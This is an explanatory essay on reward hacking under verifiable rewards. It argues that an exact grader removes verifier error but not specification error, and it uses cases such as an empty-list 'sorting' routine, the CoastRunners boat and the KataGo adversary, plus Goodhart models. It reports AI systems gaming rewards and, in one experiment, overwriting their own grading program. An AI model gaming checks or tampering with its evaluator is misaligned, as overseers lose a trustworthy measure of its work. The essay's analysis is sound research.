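# Does a perfect verifier remove reward hacking?

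## Verifiers, specifications and targets

Reward hacking is a failure in which a machine learning system trained on a reward finds a way to earn it that its designers did not want. It arises in reinforcement learning, where a system acts, receives a number as its reward, and changes so that actions that brought high numbers become more likely. Designers choose the rule that produces the number, and training reinforces whatever scores well under that rule, even when it is not what they wanted.

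Developers of large language models now often compute the reward with a program that checks each answer, for instance by comparing it with a known solution or by running it as code. How much a check that "makes no mistakes" would prevent reward hacking depends on which of two quite different meanings that phrase has.

### Policies, rewards and checks

A policy is the rule a system uses to pick its actions. A language model is itself a policy. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability to every possible text y, and an answer is one draw from those probabilities. The reward is a number attached to the pair (x, y). *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes the training of a reasoning model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The model produced 16 answers to each question, and the training algorithm made the answers whose reward was above the group's average more probable and the others less probable.

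Earlier systems mostly took their rewards from a reward model, a second neural network that learns to predict which answers people prefer. This network makes errors, and training tends to push the policy towards answers that the reward model scores too highly. DeepSeek-AI gave this as a reason for using no neural reward model on reasoning tasks. A policy can also exploit the errors of human judges. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of such cases, describes a 2017 experiment in which people judged from video whether a simulated robot hand had grasped an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to hold it.

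The alternative has the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on the training of a family of open language models. RLVR keeps the usual training objective and puts a verification function v(x, y) where the reward model used to be. The function returns a fixed amount α if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Training then maximises the average of

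v(x, y) − β · KL(policy ‖ starting model),

where the KL term measures how far the policy has moved from the model it started as, and β sets the price of moving. The *Tulu 3* team set α to 10, but the size matters little here, and 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject" will do.

Their mathematical example is GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with known answers. The program extracts the final number from the model's response and compares it with the stored answer. If the stored answer is 42, a response that ends in 42 earns the reward, regardless of what comes before it. For code, the *DeepSeek-R1* team ran each submitted program against prepared test cases. A test case for a sorting routine might pair the input [3, 1, 2] with the expected output [1, 2, 3].

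About half of the roughly 30,000 prompts in the *Tulu 3* mixture are ordinary instructions with a checkable constraint added, such as a limit on length. The verifier checks only the constraint, so an answer could meet a length limit and still be useless. *Tulu 3* documents cases of over-optimisation on prompts with constraints.

### From the designer's wish to the reward

Several steps separate what a designer wants from the reward that changes the policy, and each can fail in its own way. The designer has a target, which is whatever they want from the output or the policy, whether or not anyone has written it down. Someone then writes a specification, a condition precise enough for a machine to decide. A programmer builds a verifier, also called a grader, which takes an output and returns a reward. The reward then goes to the learning algorithm.

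A specification can leave out part of the target. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated robot arm whose designers wanted it to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. They rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm earned the reward by flipping the red block over, which raised its bottom face. The height measurement was correct. A fuller specification, Krakovna and colleagues note, would also require the top face to be above the bottom face and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block, but a designer can easily miss one of these conditions.

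Even when designers can specify their target exactly, they sometimes deliberately train on something else because learners reach the target too rarely to learn from it. In the dungeon game NetHack, a program can easily detect when a player achieves the goal, called Ascension. But an untrained player almost never gets there, so rewarding Ascension alone gives a learner nothing to learn from. Researchers therefore commonly train on the game's score instead. Dharna and colleagues recount that in a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels and repeatedly killed monsters.

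The verifier can also depart from its specification because of a bug. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) deliberately introduced such a bug. They gave models programming problems from LiveCodeBench, a public collection, along with unit tests, one of which expected a wrong output. Any submission that passed every test therefore violated the problem statement on at least one input. In the default setting, a model could instead decline to submit anything. Even correct test suites cover only finitely many inputs, so a program can pass every test and still fail on an untested input.

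Finally, the reward can be corrupted on its way to the learner. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) distinguish the reward a designer intends, the reward function a programmer implements, and the reward an agent observes. They use "reward tampering" for cases where an agent improperly influences the process that produces the observed reward. This is a separate fault, because the reward function can be exact while the process that runs it is insecure. A policy that can edit the grading script or the file of stored answers can corrupt the reward even if the script, as written, grades perfectly.

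### Two senses of "exact"

Let R(x, y) be 1 if the verifier accepts output y for prompt x, and 0 otherwise. Let c(x, y) be 1 if y meets the target, and 0 otherwise. A verifier is exact for the specification if it accepts every output that meets the written specification and rejects all others. It is exact for the target if R(x, y) = c(x, y) for every prompt and output.

An accepted error is an output that the verifier accepts (R = 1) but that misses the target (c = 0). The hacked share is the fraction of accepted outputs that miss the target. If a verifier accepts 600 answers out of 1,000 and 30 of the 600 miss the target, the hacked share is 5 per cent. In the opposite mismatch (R = 0 and c = 1), the verifier withholds reward from an output that meets the target. This can slow or skew learning, but it gives the policy no unearned reward.

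Any deterministic program is exact for the condition it computes. If a team declares that its test suite is the specification, then running the tests is an exact check by definition, even if some expected outputs are wrong. Exactness for the specification is therefore informative only when someone has stated the specification independently of the checker, as a mathematician states a theorem before anyone checks a proof.

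Exactness for the target is harder to establish because c is usually not a program. In *Intent Formalization*, an article on turning requests into checkable conditions, Lahiri (2026) argues that only the user can settle whether a specification is right. His example is the request to remove duplicates from a list. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one person expects [1, 2, 3, 4], with a single copy of each number, while another expects [1, 3, 4], with every repeated number gone. A programmer can write a flawless check for either reading, but the English request does not determine which check is right. Another complication is that c evaluates one output at a time, while designers also have wishes about the policy as a whole, such as how it behaves on tasks outside its training, that do not reduce to a verdict on a single answer.

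The two senses are easy to confuse. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) says that RLVR effectively eliminates the risk of reward hacking, then warns that a model will produce solutions that pass verification but fail to generalise. These statements conflict if "correct" has a single meaning, but they are compatible if the first concerns errors in checking the specification and the second concerns accepted errors. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) is more careful. It gives the absence of reward-model error as the advantage of RLVR and lists solutions that pass without being genuinely correct as the remaining failure.

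### The sorting routine that returns an empty list

*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026), a paper on detecting specifications that do not match the request behind them, uses a simple example. The prompt x is a request for a routine that sorts a list, and the output y is the routine's code. The specification requires the returned list to be in increasing order, meaning that no item is greater than any item after it. The verifier is a program that accepts y only with a proof that y meets this condition on every input.

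Now let y be a routine that ignores its input and returns the empty list. An empty list has no pair of items that could be out of order, so the condition holds for every input. The proof is valid and the verifier accepts it, so R = 1. Nobody who asked for a sorting routine wanted this one, so c = 0. The result is an accepted error, even though the verifier made no mistake.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes, describes an evaluation at MIT Lincoln Labs of GenProg, a system that repairs programs by evolving variants and favouring those that pass more tests. The researchers gave it a buggy sorting program and tests that measured whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list. Replacing the tests with a proof would have covered the untested inputs too, but the program would still have passed, because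 an empty list is in order whatever the input.

The repair is to add a second clause requiring the output to contain the same items as the input. For the input [3, 1, 2], this excludes the empty list as well as [1, 2] and a fixed answer such as [7, 8, 9]. But if "the same items" means only that every item of each list occurs somewhere in the other, then [1, 2] is an acceptable result for [2, 1, 2], and a routine may drop repeats without violating the specification. The clause must therefore require each item to occur as many times in the output as in the input. A list of integers then has exactly one acceptable result.

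If the designer cares only about the returned list, the two clauses together specify the target exactly. Usually a designer cares about more. The specification doesn't limit running time, so a routine may try every possible ordering of the input until it finds one that is sorted. The proof of correctness would still hold, even though 20 items have about 2.4 × 10^18 orderings. The specification also doesn't restrict side effects, so a routine could return the right list and also delete a file or send a copy of the list to somebody else.

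A specification's author can add clauses for some of this, such as a bound on the number of steps or a list of the memory that the routine may change. But each clause closes only a gap that the author thought of. Lahiri calls a specification sound if it rejects no valid behaviour, and complete if it rejects invalid behaviour. The order-only specification is sound but badly incomplete. Even people looking for such gaps can miss them. Lahiri reports that expert reviewers had labelled a specification for finding the common elements of two lists "strong" before an automated check showed that the empty list satisfied it.

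### Reward hacking and specification gaming

Specification gaming, in the definition of Krakovna and colleagues, is behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. The empty-list routine is a clear case. Reward hacking, in the sense that Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made formal, occurs when optimising an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. (A proxy reward is the one that training optimises in place of the true one.)

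Many writers use the terms interchangeably, and those who distinguish them draw the lines in different places. Krakovna and colleagues use "specification gaming" broadly. They count the training environment as part of the task specification, so the term covers both exploiting a simulator bug and tampering with the reward. Everitt and colleagues treat tampering as separate from gaming a reward function. Dharna and colleagues sort their cases by whether the agent exploited the reward or the environment, but admit that the boundary is fuzzy because the two jointly specify the task. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) introduces specification gaming as another name for reward hacking, then lists it as one of six categories of reward hacking. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that some people reserve "reward hacking" for what happens during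 training, while others apply it to any exploitation of an evaluation.

Besides using different terms, the definitions differ in whether they apply to an output or a policy. For Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, an action games the specification if it scores highly and developers or users did not intend it. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) instead compare the trained policy with a base policy, whose behaviour made the proxy look reasonable. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour, and reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. They require the correlation because otherwise optimising the exact negative of the true reward would count as reward hacking, even though it was never a sensible proxy.

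The same training run can meet one of these definitions but not the other. Suppose a base policy solves 40 problems in 100, and the verifier accepts those 40 answers and nothing else. After training, the verifier accepts 70 answers, of which 60 are right and 10 are wrong. Under the definition by outputs, the policy has gamed the specification 10 times if those 10 errors are unintended. Under the definition that Laidlaw and colleagues propose, no reward hacking has taken place, because the true success rate rose from 40 to 60 per cent. If only 35 of the 70 accepted answers were right, both definitions would apply, because the measured reward would have risen by 30 points while the true reward fell by 5.

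## The argument that an exact grader ends reward hacking

The belief that an exact grader ends reward hacking rests on a short argument:

1. Reward hacking is the exploitation of errors in grading.
2. An exact grader makes no errors in grading.
3. Therefore a policy that trains against an exact grader has nothing to exploit.

Few people write the argument out like this. It mostly appears as the reason for an engineering choice or as a passing remark, and its proponents differ considerably in how much they claim.

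### Who relies on it

The DeepSeek team argues that rule-based rewards are safer than neural reward models, which leaves open whether a policy can game rules as well. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the team avoided neural reward models on reasoning tasks because they are open to hacking, take substantial computation to retrain, and complicate the training pipeline. The team did use a model of human preferences for general requests later in training, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because it found that longer training against that model could lead to reward hacking. The Nature version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), adds that rewards assigned by a model instead of predefined rules become more open to exploitation as training goes on. It also describes "immense potential" for reinforcement learning on any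 task that a verifier can evaluate effectively.

*Tulu 3*, which introduced RLVR, is just as restrained, and its samples show how little "verifiably correct" can mean. One prompt asks for the length of a pen, in five paragraphs separated by a divider. The trained model replied with only the labels "Paragraph 1" to "Paragraph 5". A program that counts paragraphs cannot distinguish this from a reply about a pen. The paper includes this exchange among samples it considers not over-optimised. Cutting the penalty for moving away from the starting model to a tenth of its value produced outputs with no meaningful content.

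Later papers make stronger claims. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* states that "the model cannot trick a compiler or a formal proof checker". In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that the field has widely assumed verifiable rewards are difficult to game, and that the work behind PRIME, a training method, calls exact matching of answers unhackable. *VeriGate* (2026) states that rewards for final answers are difficult to hack "when the verifier is trustworthy". In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) write without qualification that in mathematics and code "the verifier is exact", and contrast this with the rubrics, learned judges and hand-written checkers used elsewhere.

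Users of theorem provers have the best grounds for such confidence. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Tao and colleagues (2025) had one AI system write a proof in ordinary mathematical language. To gain "absolute confidence" in it, they had another system, AlphaProof, translate it into Lean, a language for proofs that a small program called the kernel can check. This worked only when the proof was simple enough, and they checked harder arguments by hand. The confidence is justified but limited because, as Gupta and Joshi put it, the kernel certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement, not that the statement expresses the intended problem.

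### Two meanings of "error"

Let s(x, y) be 1 if output y meets the written specification for prompt x, and 0 otherwise. R is still the verifier's verdict, and c still records whether the output meets the target. Then, for every prompt and output,

R − c = (R − s) + (s − c).

The term R − s is verifier error, a mismatch between the verdict and the written condition. The term s − c is specification error, a mismatch between the written condition and what the designer wants. For an accepted error the left side equals 1, so one of the two terms is 1 and the other is 0. Either the verifier accepted an output that fails the written condition, or the output meets the condition but isn't what the designer wants.

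Suppose first that the grader is exact for the target. It then accepts no incorrect responses, so the hacked share is zero for every policy, however long training runs. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) defines the training objective as the probability of acceptance, averaged over prompts and sampled responses. If the reward R equals correctness c, this is the probability of a correct response. Any change that raises the measured reward then raises the true reward by the same amount, and both rank policies in the same order, so the argument is valid on this reading.

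Now suppose the grader is exact only for the specification. Then R − s is 0, but s − c still depends on how the specification was written. The objective still depends only on acceptance, so, as *Verifier Errors in RLVR* points out, it does not distinguish correct responses from hacks. If a genuine solution and an empty one both pass, the reward does not favor the genuine one.

The argument sounds convincing because each premise is plausible under a different meaning of "error". If an error is a departure from the target, the premise that defines reward hacking is close to true, but the premise about exact graders holds only for graders that match the target exactly, and showing that a grader does so takes more than showing it is deterministic. If an error is instead a departure from the specification, the premise about exact graders is true by definition, and engineers can often build such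 a grader. The premise about reward hacking is then false, because the sorting routine that returns an empty list earned its reward without any error of that kind.

A compiler checks only whether a text is a legal program, and people who train models to write code want more than legal programs. Perhaps no model will ever fool a compiler about legality, but that doesn't show that an exact grader ends reward hacking.

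Recent papers on verifiable rewards also use a broader meaning of reward hacking. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) includes weaknesses in the reward specification among the things a policy can hack, and *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) includes misspecified checks as well as flawed ones. Arunkumar and colleagues call the verifier in mathematics and code exact, but a specification error alone is enough to meet their definition of reward hacking.

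The argument also depends on an unstated premise, that the learner receives the grader's verdict as its reward. Reward tampering makes this false even when the grader is exact for the target. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which the policy could overwrite the program that evaluated it. One small model, Phi-4-mini, ended with a hack rate of 99.9 per cent and solved 1.2 per cent of the problems.

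### Whether graders in mathematics and code are exact

The argument so far assumes an exact grader. Proponents usually take it as fact that mathematics and code have one, but the measurements that Gupta and Joshi collect support this much better for one field than for the other.

Programs that compare mathematical answers rarely accept wrong ones. In one study that the review cites, at least 99 per cent of the mathematical answers they accepted were right, so if the target is a right final answer, the hacked share is 1 per cent or less. They more often reject correct ones. The same checkers accepted on average only 86 to 93 per cent of correct answers in mathematics and 35 to 58 per cent in general science. Another study tested four configurations of common checkers on mathematically identical rewrites of reference answers, such as 0.5 for 1/2, and they accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 per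 cent. These faults are serious, but they do little damage to the argument because a policy gains nothing when a correct answer is rejected. The second study also found an exploitable error, in which one checker accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or larger.

Tests of code accept some wrong solutions. When researchers expanded the tests of HumanEval, a collection of programming problems, by a factor of 80, measured success rates fell by as much as 19.3 to 28.9 per cent. SWE-bench Verified asks for repairs to real software. On 28.5 per cent of the sampled tasks, an automated attacker allowed repeated attempts found a patch that was known to be wrong but still passed the tests. These graders are exact about whether code passes the tests, but not about whether it solves the problem as stated.

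A verifier's accuracy also depends on what it is meant to reward. Gupta and Joshi observe that taking a correct final answer as the intended reward is already a decision. A designer who wants valid reasoning must count a right answer reached through flawed steps as an error that the verifier accepted, and then the figure of 0.99 no longer applies. Arunkumar and colleagues acknowledge that outcome checks in mathematics and code cannot supply ground truth about why a model reached its decision, and they built their experiment on authorization policies so that a program could grade the reasons. Their opening claim that the verifier in mathematics is very nearly exact should therefore be limited to the final answer.

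### Saving the conclusion by definition

A proponent can still use "reward hacking" in the narrow sense, only for verifier errors, where R is 1 and s is 0. An exact grader then does end reward hacking, but only by definition. The list-sorting routine still returns an empty list, and someone still has to deal with it, perhaps as specification gaming, the term used in the survey quoted above.

The distinction is useful because the two errors need different repairs. A programmer fixes a verifier error by correcting the checker, but a specification error remains until somebody rewrites the condition. Gupta and Joshi report a training experiment on medical questions that separates the two. A language model judged whether each answer met the criteria of a written rubric. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not meet rose from 39 to 65 per cent during training.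 With a strong judge, it showed no such trend. Yet the policy still got worse by a standard outside the rubric. When other judges compared the answers without using the rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent of prompts.

That result comes from a judge applying a rubric, so it is only an analogy for exact checking. But a flawless judge would have applied the same rubric.

### What an exact grader does remove

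Eliminating verifier error is an achievement, and the case for it is strongest when exact graders are compared with learned ones. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* explains why learned graders fail. A learned verifier's score is the score a perfect judge would give plus an error δ, which varies from output to output. Training searches for outputs with a high total, but it can't distinguish those that score highly because they are good from those that do so because δ is large. Random errors would average out over many samples, but the policy can learn to reliably produce an error that depends on something it controls, such as its opening words.

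Policies do learn to exploit inexact graders. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, the judge was a language model that tended to approve any response that opened like reasoning. By the end of training, 94.26 per cent of the policy's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". In another, researchers graded whole solutions to the grade-school problems of GSM8K with a process reward model, a network trained to score individual steps of reasoning, and accuracy fell from 71.11 to 31.16 per cent. Grading by exact match on the final number does not reward such tricks. *Tulu 3* also reports that the verifiable reward worked better alone than with a reward model's scores added to it.

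Hand-written checkers can also be exploited, and mathematics has some clear cases. Georgiev and colleagues used a system called AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. In AlphaEvolve, a language model proposes and modifies programs, the system runs them and scores the mathematical objects they produce, and the high scorers become the basis for further programs. This does not retrain the model, but it selects for high scores just as reinforcement learning does. The mathematicians report a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited artefacts of the set-up instead of finding genuine solutions. One cause was what they call a leaky verifier, which checked only a discrete version of a global constraint such as positivity. Another was a set-up that relied on answers from cheap and unreliable language models.

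A discrete check can pass a function that fails between the points tested. Suppose a problem asks for a function that is nowhere negative, and the checker evaluates it only at the whole numbers. The function cos(2πx) passes because it equals 1 at every whole number, although it drops to −1 halfway between them. A finer grid does not fix this, because the search can move to a function that oscillates faster. Numerical tolerance can create a similar loophole. If a checker for packings of discs allows overlaps below a millionth, a search for the largest possible radius will tend to use up that allowance, and might then beat a record only because of the tolerance. An exact check removes both loopholes by requiring a proof that the function is nowhere negative on the whole line and by using exact arithmetic for the discs.

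The mathematicians also describe a problem that exactness doesn't solve. The search was sometimes drawn to stable, trivial solutions that they wanted to avoid. A trivial solution can satisfy every constraint, and evaluating it more accurately would give the same score. They treat this as a matter of designing a cleverer verifier, which here means changing what it scores. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), another paper on work with AlphaEvolve, states that the mathematician has to design evaluation programs "whose scores genuinely reflect the intended mathematics".

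Researchers sometimes give up an exact score on purpose. For a problem about cylinders that all touch one another, Georgiev and colleagues could have counted the touching cylinders, which is the quantity of interest. They had more success with a continuous score based on distances, because it rewards near misses and so guides the search. The distance score is a new proxy, but in this case a final count can still establish whether a configuration solves the problem.

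### Games, and the dispute over KataGo

Games of pure competition are the most favourable ground for the argument. If a designer wants a program that wins at chess, the rules of chess define the target, and a few lines of code can decide who won. Nothing separates the specification from the wish, so s − c is zero by construction. A strange-looking opening that wins is a discovery, and nobody has reason to call it a hack. (A designer who also wants instructive or attractive play has a larger target, and the result of the game no longer covers it.)

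A dispute over the Go program KataGo shows how much this argument depends on everyone meaning the same rules. In 2022 Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to defeat KataGo, in work now titled *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. An early version of the second program won more than 99 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without look-ahead search, although human amateurs could easily beat that second program.

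The adversary won by exploiting how a game of Go ends. Two passes in a row finish the game. Human players then usually agree on which stones are dead, meaning that their owner could not save them, and remove these before counting. Computer Go often uses the Tromp–Taylor rules because they need no such agreement. These rules treat every stone still on the board as alive, and they count an empty region for a player only if it borders on that player's stones alone. The adversary secured one corner and scattered stones it could not save across the rest of the board, which KataGo otherwise controlled. KataGo passed, as a human might in a position so clearly won, and the adversary passed too. Because of the scattered stones, KataGo's large regions bordered on both colours and counted for neither player, while the adversary's corner counted in full.

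Critics objected that this did not count as a victory at Go, because any human scorer would have removed the scattered stones and given the game to KataGo. The researchers could reply that they had set KataGo to play under the formal rules, which made passing a blunder, since KataGo had ample time to capture the stones first.

Neither side claimed that the scoring program had made a mistake. The Tromp–Taylor count and the human count can both be correct and still give different winners for the same final board. Whether the adversary hacked its reward therefore depends on what its designers wanted. Every win was real if they wanted positions in which KataGo loses under the rules it was playing by, but nearly all of the wins should not have counted if they wanted to beat KataGo at the game people play. A better scorer could not resolve this, because the two sides disagreed about what the adversary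 was supposed to achieve.

The researchers later answered the objection with a different attack. They patched KataGo so that it no longer passed too early, then trained a new adversary against the patched version. The new adversary got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring, which wins under human scoring as well. One of the researchers, a strong amateur player, learned the method and used it to beat KataGo without computer help.

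### The boat that never finished the race

CoastRunners is also a game, but the reward was a score used as a proxy for winning. OpenAI's Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described the case in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), years before anyone trained language models on verifiable rewards. Players race motorboats, and most people would assume the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the others. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, and none directly for progress around the course. The researchers trained an agent using the points as its reward.

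The agent found a lagoon off the main route where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive as they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, hit other boats and drove the wrong way, it scored on average about 20 per cent more than human players. The reward was the game's own score, which the software read without error, so the verifier error was zero throughout and the failure came entirely from the specification.

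A defender of exact graders might answer that the points were only a proxy and that an exact grader would have checked the finishing position. Checking the position would probably have helped, but it replaces one specification with another, and "exact" now means exact for the target. Anyone who calls the verifier in mathematics and code exact in this sense would also have to show that nothing that passes the check is the equivalent of circling in the lagoon.

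### The outcome pump

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) considers the most extreme case of exactness. He imagines a device called the outcome pump, which has no mind or aims and uses a small time machine to reset time until a stated condition comes true. In effect, the device makes the stated outcome certain, and the rest of the world follows whatever course is likely given that outcome.

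In the story, your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. The pump cannot take a request in English, so you enter a condition you can measure, that your mother be far from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body far from where the building stood, which meets the condition exactly as you stated it.

Unlike the boat's failure, the pump's cannot be blamed on a weak learner, a buggy simulator or tampering with the score. It cannot be a misunderstanding either, because the pump has no understanding. The remaining problem is the gap between the condition and the wish. If you added the condition that your mother must be alive, the pump could still leave her with terrible injuries. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it includes the whole of human morality.

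That conclusion is too strong for many of the tasks that developers use verifiers for. The pump can select any physically possible course of events, so its condition has to exclude every terrible one. A grader of integer factorisations only has to select a list of numbers. If the program that submits the list can do nothing else, checking that the numbers are prime and multiply to the right total covers nearly everything anyone wants from it. An adequate check becomes harder to write as the graded system can affect more, and an agent that edits files and runs commands is closer to the pump than a program that returns one list.

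The pump also finds whatever satisfies its condition, whereas training can only reinforce outputs that the policy happens to produce. In one set of experiments that Gupta and Joshi review, eight models were trained on programming tasks in which they could overwrite the test program, and only two learned to do it. The boat and pump examples show that an exact grader can still leave something to exploit, but not how often a particular policy will find it.

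## Goodhart's law when the measurement has no error

The effect of a gap between specification and target depends on how hard somebody selects for high scores. Goodhart's law describes what such selection does to an imperfect measure. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody relies on it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." (Her "target" is the number people aim for, not what the designer wants.) Neither version mentions measurement error, and the law mostly holds without it.

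### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) distinguishes four ways optimising a proxy can break its relationship with the goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional Goodhart occurs whenever the proxy and the goal are imperfectly correlated. The candidates with the highest scores tend to be good, but their scores also tend to overstate how good they are. *Goodhart Taxonomy*, where Garrabrant first proposed the scheme, uses the example of height and basketball. Height helps, but a random seven-foot person in their twenties would probably not play as well as the best of the shorter players. If a scout who has been judging heights by eye starts using a tape measure, they will stop picking people who only looked tall, but they still won't know who can shoot.

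In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches cases so unusual that the usual relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, needed leg braces to walk, and his height of 8 feet 11 inches was not a measurement error. Some extremal failures come from the instrument. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low when the wind exceeds their design limits. A better gauge would fix that, but it would not help someone who worked out how wind speed changes with altitude near the ground and then applied the result above the atmospheric boundary layer, where the relationship is different.

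Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes the proxy by a route that bypasses the goal. A teacher can do this crudely by altering the recorded marks, which an accurate re-marking would undo. But a teacher can also drill students in general test technique. Every answer then gets the mark it deserves, yet the marks become a worse guide to what the students know about the subject. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this can happen even when the relationship between proxy and goal is fully known and understood, because the intervention itself changes that relationship.

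Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own goals. In an example from *Goodhart Taxonomy*, aspiring professional players might lie about their height, and measuring them would solve that problem completely. In a possibly apocryphal story from colonial India, the British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras in order to kill them. That scheme would have failed even if officials had counted the cobras perfectly.

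*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) illustrates two of these failures with the length of an answer, which a program can count exactly. Longer answers might be better throughout the range on which a reward model was trained but stop being better beyond it (extremal Goodhart). Or informative answers might tend to be both long and good, in which case adding words to an uninformative answer makes it longer but no better (causal Goodhart).

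### How much an exact grader gains

A simple model shows how much of the problem an exact grader can remove. Generate n candidate outputs, score each one, and keep the one with the highest score, a procedure known as best-of-n sampling. For each candidate, write

P = T + D + e,

where P is the measured score, T is the candidate's value on the target, D is the difference between the specification's score and T, and e is the grader's error. This is the earlier split between specification error and verifier error, with scores that can now take any value. An exact grader sets e to zero and leaves D as it was.

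Assume for now that T, D and e are independent and normally distributed, each with mean zero. The expected target value of a candidate with score P is then

E[T | P] = (Var(T) / Var(P)) · P, where Var(P) = Var(T) + Var(D) + Var(e).

Gao and colleagues derive this formula for a true reward plus noise. They interpret it as selection acting on the true reward and the noise in proportion to their variances.

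The highest of n scores is on average SD(P) · m, where SD(P) is the standard deviation of P and m is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. Putting this in place of P gives

E[T of the winner] = (Var(T) / Var(P)) · SD(P) · m = (Var(T) / SD(P)) · m.

For n = 100, m is about 2.51. If T, D and e all have variance 1, the results are as follows, on a scale where a randomly chosen candidate averages 0:

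| Case | SD of P | Expected target value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy grader, imperfect specification | 1.73 | 1.45 |
| Exact grader, imperfect specification | 1.41 | 1.77 |
| Exact grader, specification equal to the target | 1.00 | 2.51 |

Making the grader exact improves the winner by 22 per cent but closes only about 31 per cent of the gap to the ideal case. The winner's expected D also rises, from 1.45 to 1.77, because noise had obscured the specification's flaws as well as the candidates' merits.

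The winner under the exact grader scores 3.55 on average, twice its value on the target. Anyone who knows the variances can correct for this. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls regressional Goodhart the easiest form to beat because Bayes' theorem gives the right discount for a score, which here is one half. But halving every score leaves the candidates in the same order, so the correction makes the estimate of the winner's value more accurate without finding a better candidate.

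The formula treats D and e alike, so a perfect specification with a noisy grader would also give 1.77. In practice, e is easier to reduce. If the grader makes an independent error each time, averaging four gradings of each candidate cuts the variance of e to a quarter and raises the result from 1.45 to 1.67. Averaging does not reduce D, because D is the same each time a candidate is graded.

The benefit of an exact grader therefore depends on the specification. If Var(D) is 0.1, an exact grader raises the winner's expected target value from 1.73 to 2.39. If Var(D) is 4, it raises that value only from 1.02 to 1.12.

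In this model, more selection always helps. With 10,000 candidates, the exact grader would reach 2.72, which is higher than a perfect specification would reach with 100. *Goodhart Taxonomy* accordingly describes regressional Goodhart as the most benign of its four types, and advises anyone who faces only this type to keep choosing the highest score. A reply, *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, disputes that regressional Goodhart is an example of Goodhart's law.

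### Heavy tails

The gain from selection can disappear if extreme values of D are more common than in a normal distribution. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of a value above x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. In a power law, for example, doubling x divides the probability by a fixed factor.

If T and D are both standard normal, a candidate with a total score (T + D) of 10 from an exact grader is about 70 billion times as likely to have T = 5 and D = 5 as T = 0 and D = 10, because two moderately rare values are much more likely than one extremely rare value. If the density of D instead falls as 1/D⁴ for large D, and T is still standard normal, the combination T = 0 and D = 10 is about 17,000 times as likely as the even split. A very high score is then a sign of an extreme D and gives almost no information about T.

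Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version. If the true value and the error are independent, the error's tail is heavy, and the true value's tail is sufficiently lighter, then the expected true value of the selected candidates returns to the population average as the score required for selection rises. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, although the outcome is no worse than choosing at random. If the error's tail is sufficiently light instead, and the true value has no upper bound, they prove that the expected true value grows without limit. Their error term covers everything that separates the score from the true value, so making the grader exact does not prevent catastrophic Goodhart if D has the heavy tail.

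The target can fall even without extreme selection. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyses a target confined between 0 and 1 with a power-law discrepancy. As selection tightens, the expected target first rises, then drops sharply and returns to its starting value. By the paper's rough rule for safe selection, if the discrepancy follows a power law and the score and target have a correlation of 0.99, picking anything narrower than the top 14 per cent can be counter-productive. With a normal discrepancy and the same correlation, the formula allows selection down to about one candidate in 50 billion before the score stops being informative among those selected. A correlation measured on ordinary candidates is therefore a poor guide to how the score will behave under strong selection.

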